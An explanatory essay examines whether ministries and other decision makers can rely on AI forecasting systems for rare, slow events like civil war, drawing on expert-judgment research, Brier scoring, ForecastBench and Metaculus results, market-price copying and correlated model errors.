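# Should decision makers rely on AI forecasters in low-validity domains?

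## What an AI forecaster is and what makes a domain low in validity

An AI forecaster is a system, built on one or more large language models, that gives probabilities for future events, usually after searching for current news. Developers test these systems on public questions, such as whether inflation will exceed 3% next month, and the best now score about as well as leading human forecasters on such short-range questions. But governments, investors and aid agencies often want to know about events that are rarer and unfold more slowly.

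A foreign ministry that pays for roads and police training in a partner country might ask an AI forecaster whether civil war will break out there within a year. Suppose the forecaster answers 8%. The ministry could pull its staff out, move money into mediation or carry on as before, and each choice would be damaging if the number is wrong. Eight percent may be alarming or ordinary, depending on how often comparable countries fall into civil war. The system may also give 8% to nearly every fragile state. If the year passes without a civil war, the ministry will have learned very little about the forecast's accuracy, because peace is the more likely outcome whether the forecast is 1%, 8% or 30%.

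### When judgment deserves trust

Psychologists first studied this problem in human experts. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they name two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are observable signs reliably related to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

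A nurse in a neonatal ward meets both conditions, since infections show early signs and she soon learns from the infant's condition whether her hunch was right. A stock trader does not meet both, because any public information that predicted a share's future price would already be reflected in its current price. In either case, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgment is right. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, regardless of its quality.

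A low-validity domain is a field where the available cues predict outcomes only weakly and feedback is too slow or rare to learn from. Kahneman and Klein use "validity" more narrowly, for the link between cues and outcomes, and treat feedback separately. The label can cover three different problems, which call for different responses.

Weak cues are signs that shift the odds only a little. Kahneman and Klein's example is consumer lending, where few borrowers default and nothing in an application clearly identifies them. Lenders still do well by applying a formula to many similar cases.

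When feedback is scarce, good cues may exist, but nobody can find out which ones they are. Kahneman and Klein observe that analysts of international conflict may get ample feedback on their short-term calls, while feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Feedback can also mislead. They retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which infected them and made his predictions come true. Conversely, a warning can look false because it prompted a ministry to mediate and the mediation worked.

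Irreducible chance is present when an outcome depends on things nobody could have observed beforehand. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, give the Arab uprisings of that year as an example. Intelligence analysts had known for years that the conditions for unrest existed in Tunisia and Egypt. The trigger was one fruit seller's suicidal protest, and what followed depended on millions of people guessing whether others would join in. More data and computing power do not remove that kind of limit. A field can still be high in validity when chance plays a large part in it. Kahneman and Klein put poker in that category because the better bets reliably win more often.

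### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested these ideas in a long study of political and economic forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment*, first published in 2005, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists. Collins describes the usual format in his review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The benchmark was a "chimp" that assigned each outcome a probability of one third.

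The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than rules that simply predicted more of the same. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) reports that the best experts could explain at most 20% of the variability in outcomes, compared with 25% to 30% for crude rules and 47% for sophisticated statistical models.

Kahneman and Klein conclude from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is a "zero-validity" activity, a task that is "simply impossible". That is hard to reconcile with a formula accounting for 47% of the variability, at least for Tetlock's questions taken together. The formula must have captured some regularity that the experts failed to use.

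The study was also hard on the experts. According to Collins, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that the three-way format made random guessing look better because it had already ruled out the silly answers. Berkeley undergraduates who took the same test did far worse than the experts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts answered anonymously and had no competition to win, so the design did not draw out their best work.

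From 2011 to 2013 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on more than 200 geopolitical questions. Tetlock's team won, and its best method of pooling forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of all daily forecasts. Each year the team moved its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite groups of "superforecasters". Their results did not slide back toward the average the following year, as they would have if they were due to luck. So those questions had cues that people could learn to use, though only questions that resolved (received their official answer) during the tournament could be scored.

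Simple formulas often outperform professionals where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Statistical analysis is better at picking up faint cues, but much of the advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who classified patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality-test profiles, and he fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. Each formula contained no information its clinician lacked, but it used the same weights every time. On new cases, it nearly always beat the clinician.

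Kahneman and Klein list five demanding requirements for such formulas: a sound choice of variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and stable conditions. Several of these are hard to meet for civil war, especially the body of similar cases.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure for comparing forecasters is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. A lower score is better. If the ministry's system gives war an 8% chance, it scores (0.08 − 0)² = 0.0064 if no war comes and (0.08 − 1)² = 0.8464 if war does. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) note in *ForecastBench*, a regularly updated test of AI forecasters, that a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and that the Brier score gives forecasters a reason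 to be truthful. For example, when the real chance is 8%, a forecast of 8% scores 0.0736 on average, while a forecast of 20% scores 0.088.

For rare events, 0.25 is far too easy a target. A better one is the base rate, which is how often such events have happened in comparable past cases. Choosing those cases takes judgment, because the rate across all countries and years will differ from the rate among countries that have just had a coup.

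The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, which a decision maker needs to consider separately. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its probabilities imply, so that about 8% of the events it puts at 8% occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. One measure of it is the area under the curve, on which a coin flip scores 0.5. For forecasts of war, this is the chance that a randomly chosen country that had a war received a higher probability than a randomly chosen country that did not, with ties counting half.

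Imagine 100 fragile countries, 8 of which will have a civil war this year, and three ways of forecasting them.

| Forecasts for the 100 countries | Calibrated? | Area under the curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% for every country | Yes | 0.50 | 0.0736 |
| 30% for 20 countries, where 6 wars occur; 2.5% for the other 80, where 2 occur | Yes | 0.80 | 0.0615 |
| 60% for the same 20 countries; 5% for the other 80 | No | 0.80 | 0.0800 |

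The forecaster who says 8% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one country from another. If the ministry has money for 20 mediation missions, it has to choose the countries at random, and on average it will reach 1.6 of the 8 wars. Sending the missions to the 20 countries rated at 30% reaches 6, although the forecasts that identify those countries improve the Brier score by only 0.012.

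The exaggerated forecasts in the last row pick out the same 20 countries, so they would be just as useful for deciding where to place missions, but they score worse than the base rate. They would do real damage if the ministry used the 60% figure to decide whether to evacuate. Whether it matters more to pick out the right countries or to give accurate probabilities depends on the decision.

Another benchmark is the crowd forecast, a probability taken from many people. It can be a pooled estimate from a forecasting platform or a price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar if war breaks out trades at eight cents, the implied chance of war is roughly 8%, ignoring fees. Prices can respond to news very quickly. When Elon Musk announced on 27 June 2025 that the Grok 4 model would be released just after 4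 July, the market's probability of a release that year jumped to between 95% and 99%.

### From question to probability

That example comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which also describes in unusual detail how one of these systems works. The team built the system at Bridgewater, an investment firm, and measured most of its steps on 498 ForecastBench questions.

The process starts with a question that has a definite answer. "Will there be civil war?" has to be restated as, for example, whether battle deaths will exceed a given number by a given date, according to a named source. A language model's training data stop at a cutoff date, so the system then searches for later news. In the Bridgewater system, the model writes its own queries, reads the results and writes more queries based on them. Search lowered the Brier score from 0.1230 to 0.1140 on the ForecastBench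 questions. Search mattered far more on 64 live market questions that closed in August 2025, where the system scored 0.1002 with it and 0.3609 without it, considerably worse than answering 50% to every question.

The system makes ten separate runs because single runs are unstable and may, for example, miss a key article or rely on the wrong base rate. Averaging the ten forecasts improved the score from 0.1182, for a run picked at random, to 0.1140. Another model run, the supervisor, then compares the ten written rationales for disagreements and searches for facts that might settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only when it reports high confidence in the change, and this step improved the score to 0.1125. A model that only read the ten forecasts and chose a number scored worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers.

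Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, so the system's last step moves the pooled probability away from 50% with Platt scaling, which here multiplies its log-odds by √3. For example, a pooled forecast of 20%, or odds of 4 to 1 against, becomes about 11 to 1 against, and the system reports roughly 8%. With this correction, the full system scored 0.1076.

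So the ministry's 8% may have been 20% before the correction, and the ministry has reason to ask the supplier for both figures. The correction improved forecasts on a broad mix of questions. In a field of rare events, the unadjusted number might already be about right, and the same formula would turn a sound 8% into 1.4%.

Evidence from other systems on recalibrating and pooling forecasts is mixed. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis by a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI forecasters, reports that recalibrating tournament entries improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. In the platform's later survey, *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026), systems that pushed their probabilities toward 0 or 1 tended to score lower, and pooling was also faintly linked to lower scores. The survey tested 33 features across about 42 systems, and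 none of the links was statistically significant after correction. It is therefore weak evidence against either step, though it suggests that neither guarantees quality.

AI forecasters vary a good deal in design. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes xAI's Grok system as averaging eight forecasts, with no supervisor and no final adjustment. Metaculus has had strong results from in-house systems that do one search, run one simple prompt five times and pool the answers. A test result applies to the particular system tested, including its model, search tools and any final adjustment.

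### What carries over to a machine

The great strength of simple formulas is their consistency, but a language model may give different answers to the same inputs, so developers pool the results of several runs. In Alur and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit came by the fifth run. Pooling cancels only random variation, so if ten runs all rely on the same misleading article, their average will be wrong too.

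A language model shares the formula's skill with faint cues only in part. A statistical model gets its weights from a table of past cases. A language model has taken in a huge amount of writing about past conflicts, but nobody has necessarily fitted its judgments to a record of which countries did and did not go to war. Its breadth may still be more useful than it sounds. According to Gardner and Tetlock, extra knowledge stops improving political forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers, and a model with a search tool can plausibly read at least that much about any country.

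AI forecasters lack some human failings. Tetlock's experts had reputations to protect and were slow to admit mistakes, while a machine has no career at stake. However, Karger and colleagues warn that developers have financial reasons to exaggerate their models' accuracy. Irreducible chance also limits AI forecasters as much as it limits people.

AI forecasters differ most from human analysts in how much feedback they can get. An analyst may see a few dozen of her forecasts resolve in a decade, while a developer can run a system over thousands of resolved questions and adjust it between rounds. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) says that most of the work behind its tournament-leading system was done this way. However, the method needs a large stock of resolved questions, and more computing can't supply them for rare events such as civil wars.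 The conflict analysts Kahneman and Klein describe became overconfident because they extended their confidence from short-term forecasts, where they had feedback, to long-term ones, where they had almost none. A ministry would make the same mistake if it trusted an AI system's forecasts of a country's next five years because the system had topped a leaderboard of questions settled within months.

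## Reading the live record against human forecasters

In a live test, a forecaster has to state a probability before anyone knows the outcome, so the answer cannot be in a model's training data or its search results, and the developer cannot keep adjusting the system until it gets the answer right. A test on past events can have any of these problems. Metaculus reviewed several papers that claimed AI had caught up with top forecasters and was not persuaded, because the papers relied on questions that had already resolved.

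Live tests are slow and tend to use questions that resolve within weeks or months, but they are still the best evidence a buyer can get. ForecastBench and the seasonal Metaculus tournaments are two long-running tests that compare AI forecasters with highly skilled people.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench. It issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks and updates the scores each night as questions resolve. Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates and public data series. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) gives examples, including whether the Philippines will have more riots over a particular 30 days than its average over the previous year, and whether a measure of expected US inflation will be higher in twelve months.

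The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Examples include whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between June and September 2025, and whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

ForecastBench's human benchmark is still the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Today's systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts every score for difficulty. It judges a market question's difficulty by how accurately the market price predicted the outcome. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, based on the overlap in which questions forecasters answered.

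Suppose an older model trailed the superforecasters by 0.03 Brier points on dataset questions in 2024, and a new model beats the older one by 0.03 in 2026. The adjustment would place the new model level with the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question. The comparison is fair only if the older model was as good in 2026 as in 2024. If its knowledge had become outdated, it would be easier to beat, and the new model would look better than it is.

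In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information on each and pools the forecasts of several models.

The institute calculated a p-value for each leading system, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually accept a difference as real only when the p-value is below 0.05, so none of these systems was clearly worse than the superforecasters. But a high p-value does not establish that two forecasters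 are equally accurate, because a noisy test can miss a real gap. The evidence for parity is better for Cassi's system than for the other three, which could well be somewhat worse than the superforecasters.

The results by question type are more informative. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions by May, which is not very surprising, since looking up figures and working out base rates helps on those questions. Market questions more often require judgment about one-off events. In July, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry became the first AI systems to rank above the superforecasters on those too. In April, the superforecasters had still led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8.

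Those two figures are on the Brier Index, which ForecastBench adopted in March 2026. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by autumn the best AI forecasters scored 68.8 overall, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters and 62.8 for ordinary people. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097 for the first two groups and 0.138 for ordinary people.

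Harford points out that a score of 68.9 is far from perfect. A forecaster would get the same score by giving 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that did not. Index scores from different dates also should not be compared. *The copier line*, an analysis of the leaderboard, found that a change in the scaling lowered the superforecasters' index by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts, made in 2024, had not changed.

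Luck also affects the top of a leaderboard with hundreds of entries. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions. By mid-April three had fallen back below them. Luck is less likely to explain the July board, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters, but the institute warns that rankings may shift as more questions resolve.

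The institute also concedes that its comparison "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". It promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, which would largely settle the comparison. Harford wrote in October that the institute was still gathering them. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but for ForecastBench he still linked to the July announcement. The institute does not appear to have published the new round by early December.

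### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus recruits human forecasters for each comparison, so it does not need to extrapolate. Ten professionals, called Pros, answer some of the bots' questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of those. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by mid-March.

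Metaculus chooses the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros did not answer. This is useful because a bot that reached the top ten through luck on those questions is no more likely than any other bot to be lucky on the questions both groups answered. Metaculus then pools the forecasts within each group of ten and scores the bot team against the Pro team.

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 57% instead of 70%.

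| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Were the Pros clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress over the first four seasons and then almost closed the gap with human forecasters within a year. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the gap was −28.63 to −11.41 for April to June 2025 and −4.87 to 2.37 for spring 2026. The intervals don't overlap, so luck with the questions is unlikely to explain the improvement.

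*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the remaining gap. The further change since spring was also too small to be significant. A buyer can reasonably conclude that a pool of the best bots now does about as well as a pool of professionals on questions like these, though either could still have a small advantage.

In the spring, the bot team lost to the Pros on 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and 9 multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but beat them on 21 numeric questions (3.47). A year earlier it had lost on all three types, scoring −23.2 on the numeric ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into so few questions of each type. Still, decision makers often need a range for a quantity, such as the number of refugees who will arrive, and there is no sign in these results that bots are weaker at such questions.

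Individual bots do worse than the bot team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot. In summer, four Pros did, and Pros held six of the top ten places. A ministry will usually buy one system rather than ten, so the top bot's score against the Pro team, −4.51 in spring, may be more relevant. Adding bots to the team helps only if they are good. In summer, for example, the pooled forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

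The individual rankings somewhat understate the bots' performance, however, because they are based on total points. One bot from Preseen, a forecasting company, averaged more points per question than six of the Pros, but it did not answer 28 of the 99 questions and came fifteenth.

Metaculus notes that human forecasters, including its Pros, use language models too. It is therefore comparing automated systems with skilled people who may have AI help, and a ministry cannot use the comparison to judge how the same people would do without that help.

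Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions open to both people and bots. Metaculus's own entry, which used a general-purpose Google model with a news search, came 37th of 551 in summer 2025. Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and Preseen's system came third. By 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in that year's summer Cup, including first. When the Cup ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, and an AI won for the first time, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

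The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros, though it attracts headlines. With hundreds of entrants and so few questions, the winner needs luck as well as skill. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likens Cup placings to exhibition results, even though he works with Preseen and has reason to promote them. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

### Good Judgment's objections

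Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, disputes the claim of parity. It has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies, but its objections are specific enough to check.

*Not So Fast*, which Good Judgment published soon after the July announcement, mainly objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with a human record that has not been updated since 2024. The institute acknowledges this, and only the new superforecaster round can fix it. Metaculus' tournaments partly address the objection because their human forecasts are recent.

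Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmarks up to date, and quoted it as saying that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin". That was true of the four seasons up to June 2025. The spring 2026 result came out only in September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). So the evidence that Good Judgment preferred now also points to near parity. Metaculus has no obvious reason to overstate the bots' performance, since it offers its Pros' services to clients.

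Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone, under time pressure and with little chance to update their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports an average of about eight forecasters per question. Even a basic client project uses 16 or more, some of them assigned to challenge the group's reasoning. The company cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals.

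This objection is largely right. Metaculus' Pro team pools separate forecasts rather than debating its way to one answer, so neither test has compared AI with superforecasters at their best. The size of the difference is unknown. Good Judgment says that language models have not matched its forecasters in client work, but it calls the sample small and gives no figures.

The test favours the humans in one way, because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The advantage matters less now than it did in 2025, because systems such as Cassi's pool several models.

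The most important objection for low-validity domains concerns the choice of questions. Good Judgment argues that dataset questions suit machines because they come with plenty of past data, clear base rates and quick feedback. It adds that developers now know the templates and can train for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024. It also considers many of the market questions too easy to answer from records, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It says clients bring new geopolitical situations with little data. The company also complains that some models repeat the market prices that ForecastBench shows them.

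This objection applies only partly to Metaculus. People write its questions, on subjects from elections to nuclear risk, and some use numeric or multiple-choice formats that ForecastBench lacks. But as Good Judgment points out, all of Metaculus's tournament questions resolve within months. Neither record contains much about rare or distant events, so the objection still holds for the questions that a foreign ministry finds hardest.

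### Comparing the record with the decision maker's own questions

A decision maker can directly check Good Judgment's complaint about question choice. The ministry should first write down the questions its decisions depend on, worded so that each will have a definite answer. It should note each question's topic, the time until the answer is known, and the rough base rate. It can then mark which of its questions resemble those that ForecastBench and Metaculus have already scored. For the ministry with projects in a fragile country, the list might look like this.

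| Question | Topic | Horizon | How common? | Does the live record cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be more riots next month than in an average month? | Unrest | 1 month | Common | Yes: ForecastBench asks this from a template |
| Will the governing party win the election? | Politics | 3 months | Common | Yes: both organisations ask about elections |
| Will border fighting cause 100 military casualties by autumn? | Conflict | 4 months | Rare | Partly: similar questions exist, but not many |
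| Will civil war break out within a year? | Conflict | 1 year | Very rare | Barely: there are too few cases to score |
| Will the peace agreement still hold in five years? | Conflict | 5 years | Uncertain | No: both records began in 2024 |
| Would sending mediators reduce the risk of war? | Effect of an action | 1 year | Does not apply | No: nobody can observe both outcomes |

A track record covers a new question only if the scored questions resemble it in all three of topic, horizon and rarity. Good results on riots don't support a forecast of civil war, although both are political violence. Riots are much more common than civil wars, and last year's monthly average is a good guide to how many will occur next month.

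The forecast horizon needs checking against the age of the system as well as the age of the benchmark. A version released in June 2026 cannot have a full record on one-year questions until after June 2027. Results from an earlier version are some help, but they may be a poor guide to the current one, because Metaculus' scores changed so much between mid-2025 and early 2026.

When a benchmark covers the kind of question the ministry needs answered, the ministry should ask the supplier for its score on that kind alone. ForecastBench takes its riot questions from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, so a supplier that has entered the benchmark could report its accuracy on those separately. Its overall score could be high because it forecasts share prices and swimming records well, even if it forecasts riots poorly.

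Even on covered questions, matching the top forecasters is only as useful as those forecasters are accurate. Alexander gives the example of AI progress, about which the best human and machine forecasters have both been too cautious year after year. In summer 2026, both groups gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it then did. The ministry should therefore also record, next to each covered question, how much better than the base rate the human forecasters did, if anyone has measured it.

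## Checking whether the forecast adds anything to the crowd

An AI forecaster can get a high score by repeating the price on a prediction market. The ministry can look up that price for free, so it needs to know what the AI forecast adds and how accurate the system would be on questions that no market covers.

### How crowd opinion gets into an AI forecast

A model can get the crowd's forecast most directly from its prompt. On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants to the main leaderboard receive the market price as of about ten days before their forecasts are due. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5, then the top-scoring model, had mostly copied that price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so this result isn't evidence about today's best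 systems, but it shows that a model can lead on market questions while doing almost no forecasting of its own.

A system that can search may find the crowd's view even if the prompt leaves it out. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four AI systems for probabilities about a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches. The prompt contained no odds, yet each system's probabilities had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting market's. Claude cited the market in every forecast. Gemini cited it in only 12% of its forecasts, but its probabilities were still close to the odds. It may have read the odds without mentioning them, or it may have reached similar probabilities from the same team news that bettors used. The same problem arises with financial questions, where Good Judgment points to an AI system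 that relied heavily on market trackers to forecast Federal Reserve decisions.

The third route is training, since language models learn from text that people wrote, including their mistaken expectations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three 2024-era models with those of Metaculus's human crowd on five topics. The models overestimated the likelihood of events most on roughly the same topics as the crowd had before ChatGPT's release. On technology, both gave probabilities about 25 percentage points too high on average. The crowd can't have learned this from chatbots that did not yet exist, so the models probably learned it from people. The evidence is thin, however, because the correlation of 0.87 between the two patterns is based on five topics (p = 0.053) and the technology result on 16 questions.

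### ForecastBench entries against the market price

*The copier line*, a pseudonymous paper from August 2026, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better once the author corrected for the number of tests.

The correction matters because the author estimates that 90 entries might have been exactly as good as the price, and about two of those would look better by chance. The two entries that did look better were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. The author argues that both should be tested without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had topped the same leaderboard a few weeks earlier.

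The scores on market questions in August were as follows.

| Forecast | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price in the prompt, submitted unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| The market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
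| Cassi's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The baseline models' index was more than 16 points higher when they were given the market price, but they would have done better still by submitting that price unchanged as their forecast. Without the price, they barely beat a forecaster who always answers 50%. These models had no search tools, and the figures are medians over 30 runs, so the newest models may do considerably better.

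The post's arithmetic agrees with the institute's published methods. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines the Brier Index as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The market price on the due date has an average Brier score of 0.0769, which gives a Brier Index of 72.3. The older price in the prompt has a Brier score 0.0076 worse, which gives an index of 70.9. The same method reproduces the published scores for Cassi's system and the superforecasters.

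The post's claim that 442 entries lost to the price they had received is misleading. The test behind that number uses the benchmark's difficulty-adjusted score, which depends on the newer price from the due date. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better than the older price in the prompt. For a buyer, the newer price is the fairer comparison, because the ministry can look up today's price too.

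A forecast that closely matches the market price was not necessarily copied from it. One highly ranked anonymous entry put 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. But about half of all market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would give much the same answer to those. Outside teams also don't publish their prompts, so nobody can tell which prices their systems were given.

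Vaticinus Research, a company that develops forecasting systems, reached a similar conclusion from the same public data. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measured how much better the price predicts outcomes when combined with a model's forecast. Across 25 rounds, adding a standard model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. In the only round with human data, adding a superforecaster's forecast raised it by about 9%. Superforecasters also added more than standard models when the company compared them on the same 56 questions, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from almost nothing to about 19%. Specialised systems from outside teams did slightly better than standard models, mostly because of one good round.

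The best evidence on the other side comes from the Bridgewater system. Alur and colleagues tested it on 76 past market questions, with the largest prediction-market sites blocked. It scored 0.085 without the market price and 0.075 with it, compared with 0.096 for the price alone (lower is better). But in their larger test on 322 busier markets, the price scored 0.1106 and the system 0.1258. So a good system can add information that a market price lacks, but a buyer shouldn't assume it does on heavily traded questions.

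### Which human biases carry over

Besides the shared optimism about technology, AI systems may inherit mistakes from betting odds. One well-known mistake is favourite-longshot bias, in which bettors pay too much for outsiders, so favourites win more often than the odds imply. At the World Cup, teams that the market gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time. The four AI systems in Ding and colleagues' study followed the odds and were also underconfident about their top picks. These results fit the bias, but heavy favourites won about as often as their odds implied, and a single tournament with few upsets could produce the same pattern by luck.

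Other biases seem weaker in newer models. One is anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments in which high and low anchors shifted the estimates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites later work that found less anchoring in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That work studied price negotiations, so it may not carry over to forecasts. The same paper cites a comparison in which GPT-5's judgments broke rules of probability 18.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for people's. One such rule is that the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

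Some of the AI models' lean towards "yes" seems not to come from the human crowd. Spiro's three models gave events probabilities that were 7 to 14 points too high on average. On health questions they were 12 points too high, while the human crowd before ChatGPT was 2 points too low. On economics they were 8 points too high, while the crowd was almost exactly right. Those errors cannot have come from this particular crowd, but the samples are again small, with 34 questions on health and 20 on economics.

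Overconfidence varies from system to system. Spiro found it in mid-range forecasts, where events that the models put at about 50% happened less than half the time. Alur and colleagues and Ding's team found the opposite problem. A buyer therefore has to measure a system's overconfidence before correcting for it.

The format of a question can also create what looks like a bias. A draw is rarely the most likely result of a match, so even a well-informed forecaster who had to name one result would pick very few draws. In *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), six AI systems named one result for each World Cup match. Each system picked between 8 and 14 draws, although 27 matches were drawn. Ding's systems gave probabilities instead, and on average put draws at 23% or 24%, close to the actual rate of 26%.

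### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

If the ministry consults three AI systems and all three forecast 8%, their agreement is much better evidence than a single forecast only if each system could have been wrong independently of the others.

Wang and colleagues' six systems, each from a different company, agreed on the result in 76.0% of matches but were right in only 63.9% on average. All six received the same team notes and the same bookmaker's line, and they picked the bookmaker's favourite between 85.6% and 90.4% of the time. Always picking the favourite would have been right 64.4% of the time. A majority vote of the six was right 65.4% of the time, slightly less often than the best single system.

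In Ding's results, the four systems made the same pick in 92% of matches. Those unanimous picks were right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as each system's picks overall, so agreement gave almost no extra reason to believe a pick. Disagreement was more informative, since the systems split only on matches that were close according to the market.

Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Averaging n equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation r helps roughly as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For three models at 0.77, that is 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, though Spiro puts it at 1.3. Adding more models hardly helps. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a study of infectious-disease forecasting, found a cluster of 14 models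 with an average correlation of 0.86. By the same formula, averaging them helps about as much as averaging 1.15 independent models.

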